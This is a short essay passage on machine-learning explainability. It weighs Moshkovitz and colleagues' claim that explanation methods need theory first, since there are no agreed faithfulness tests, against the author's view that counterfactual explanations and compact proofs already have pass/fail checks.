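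One objection is that good explanation methods may come before the theory, as in deep learning, where engineers found architectures that worked long before anyone could explain why. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this unlikely because deep learning researchers had a clear measure of progress, such as whether a network classified more photographs correctly than its predecessor. There is no such measure for explanation methods, since the methods disagree with one another and so do the tests of faithfulness.

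I find this reply convincing for feature attribution, where even the choice between zeros and noise in a test can change which method ranks first. But it supports the need for agreed tests rather than for theory. Deep learning managed without a theory because it had such tests. Counterfactual explanations and compact proofs already have comparable tests, because each one either passes its check or fails. For these, people can reasonably try heuristic ideas first and look for a theory later, because the bad ideas will visibly fail.
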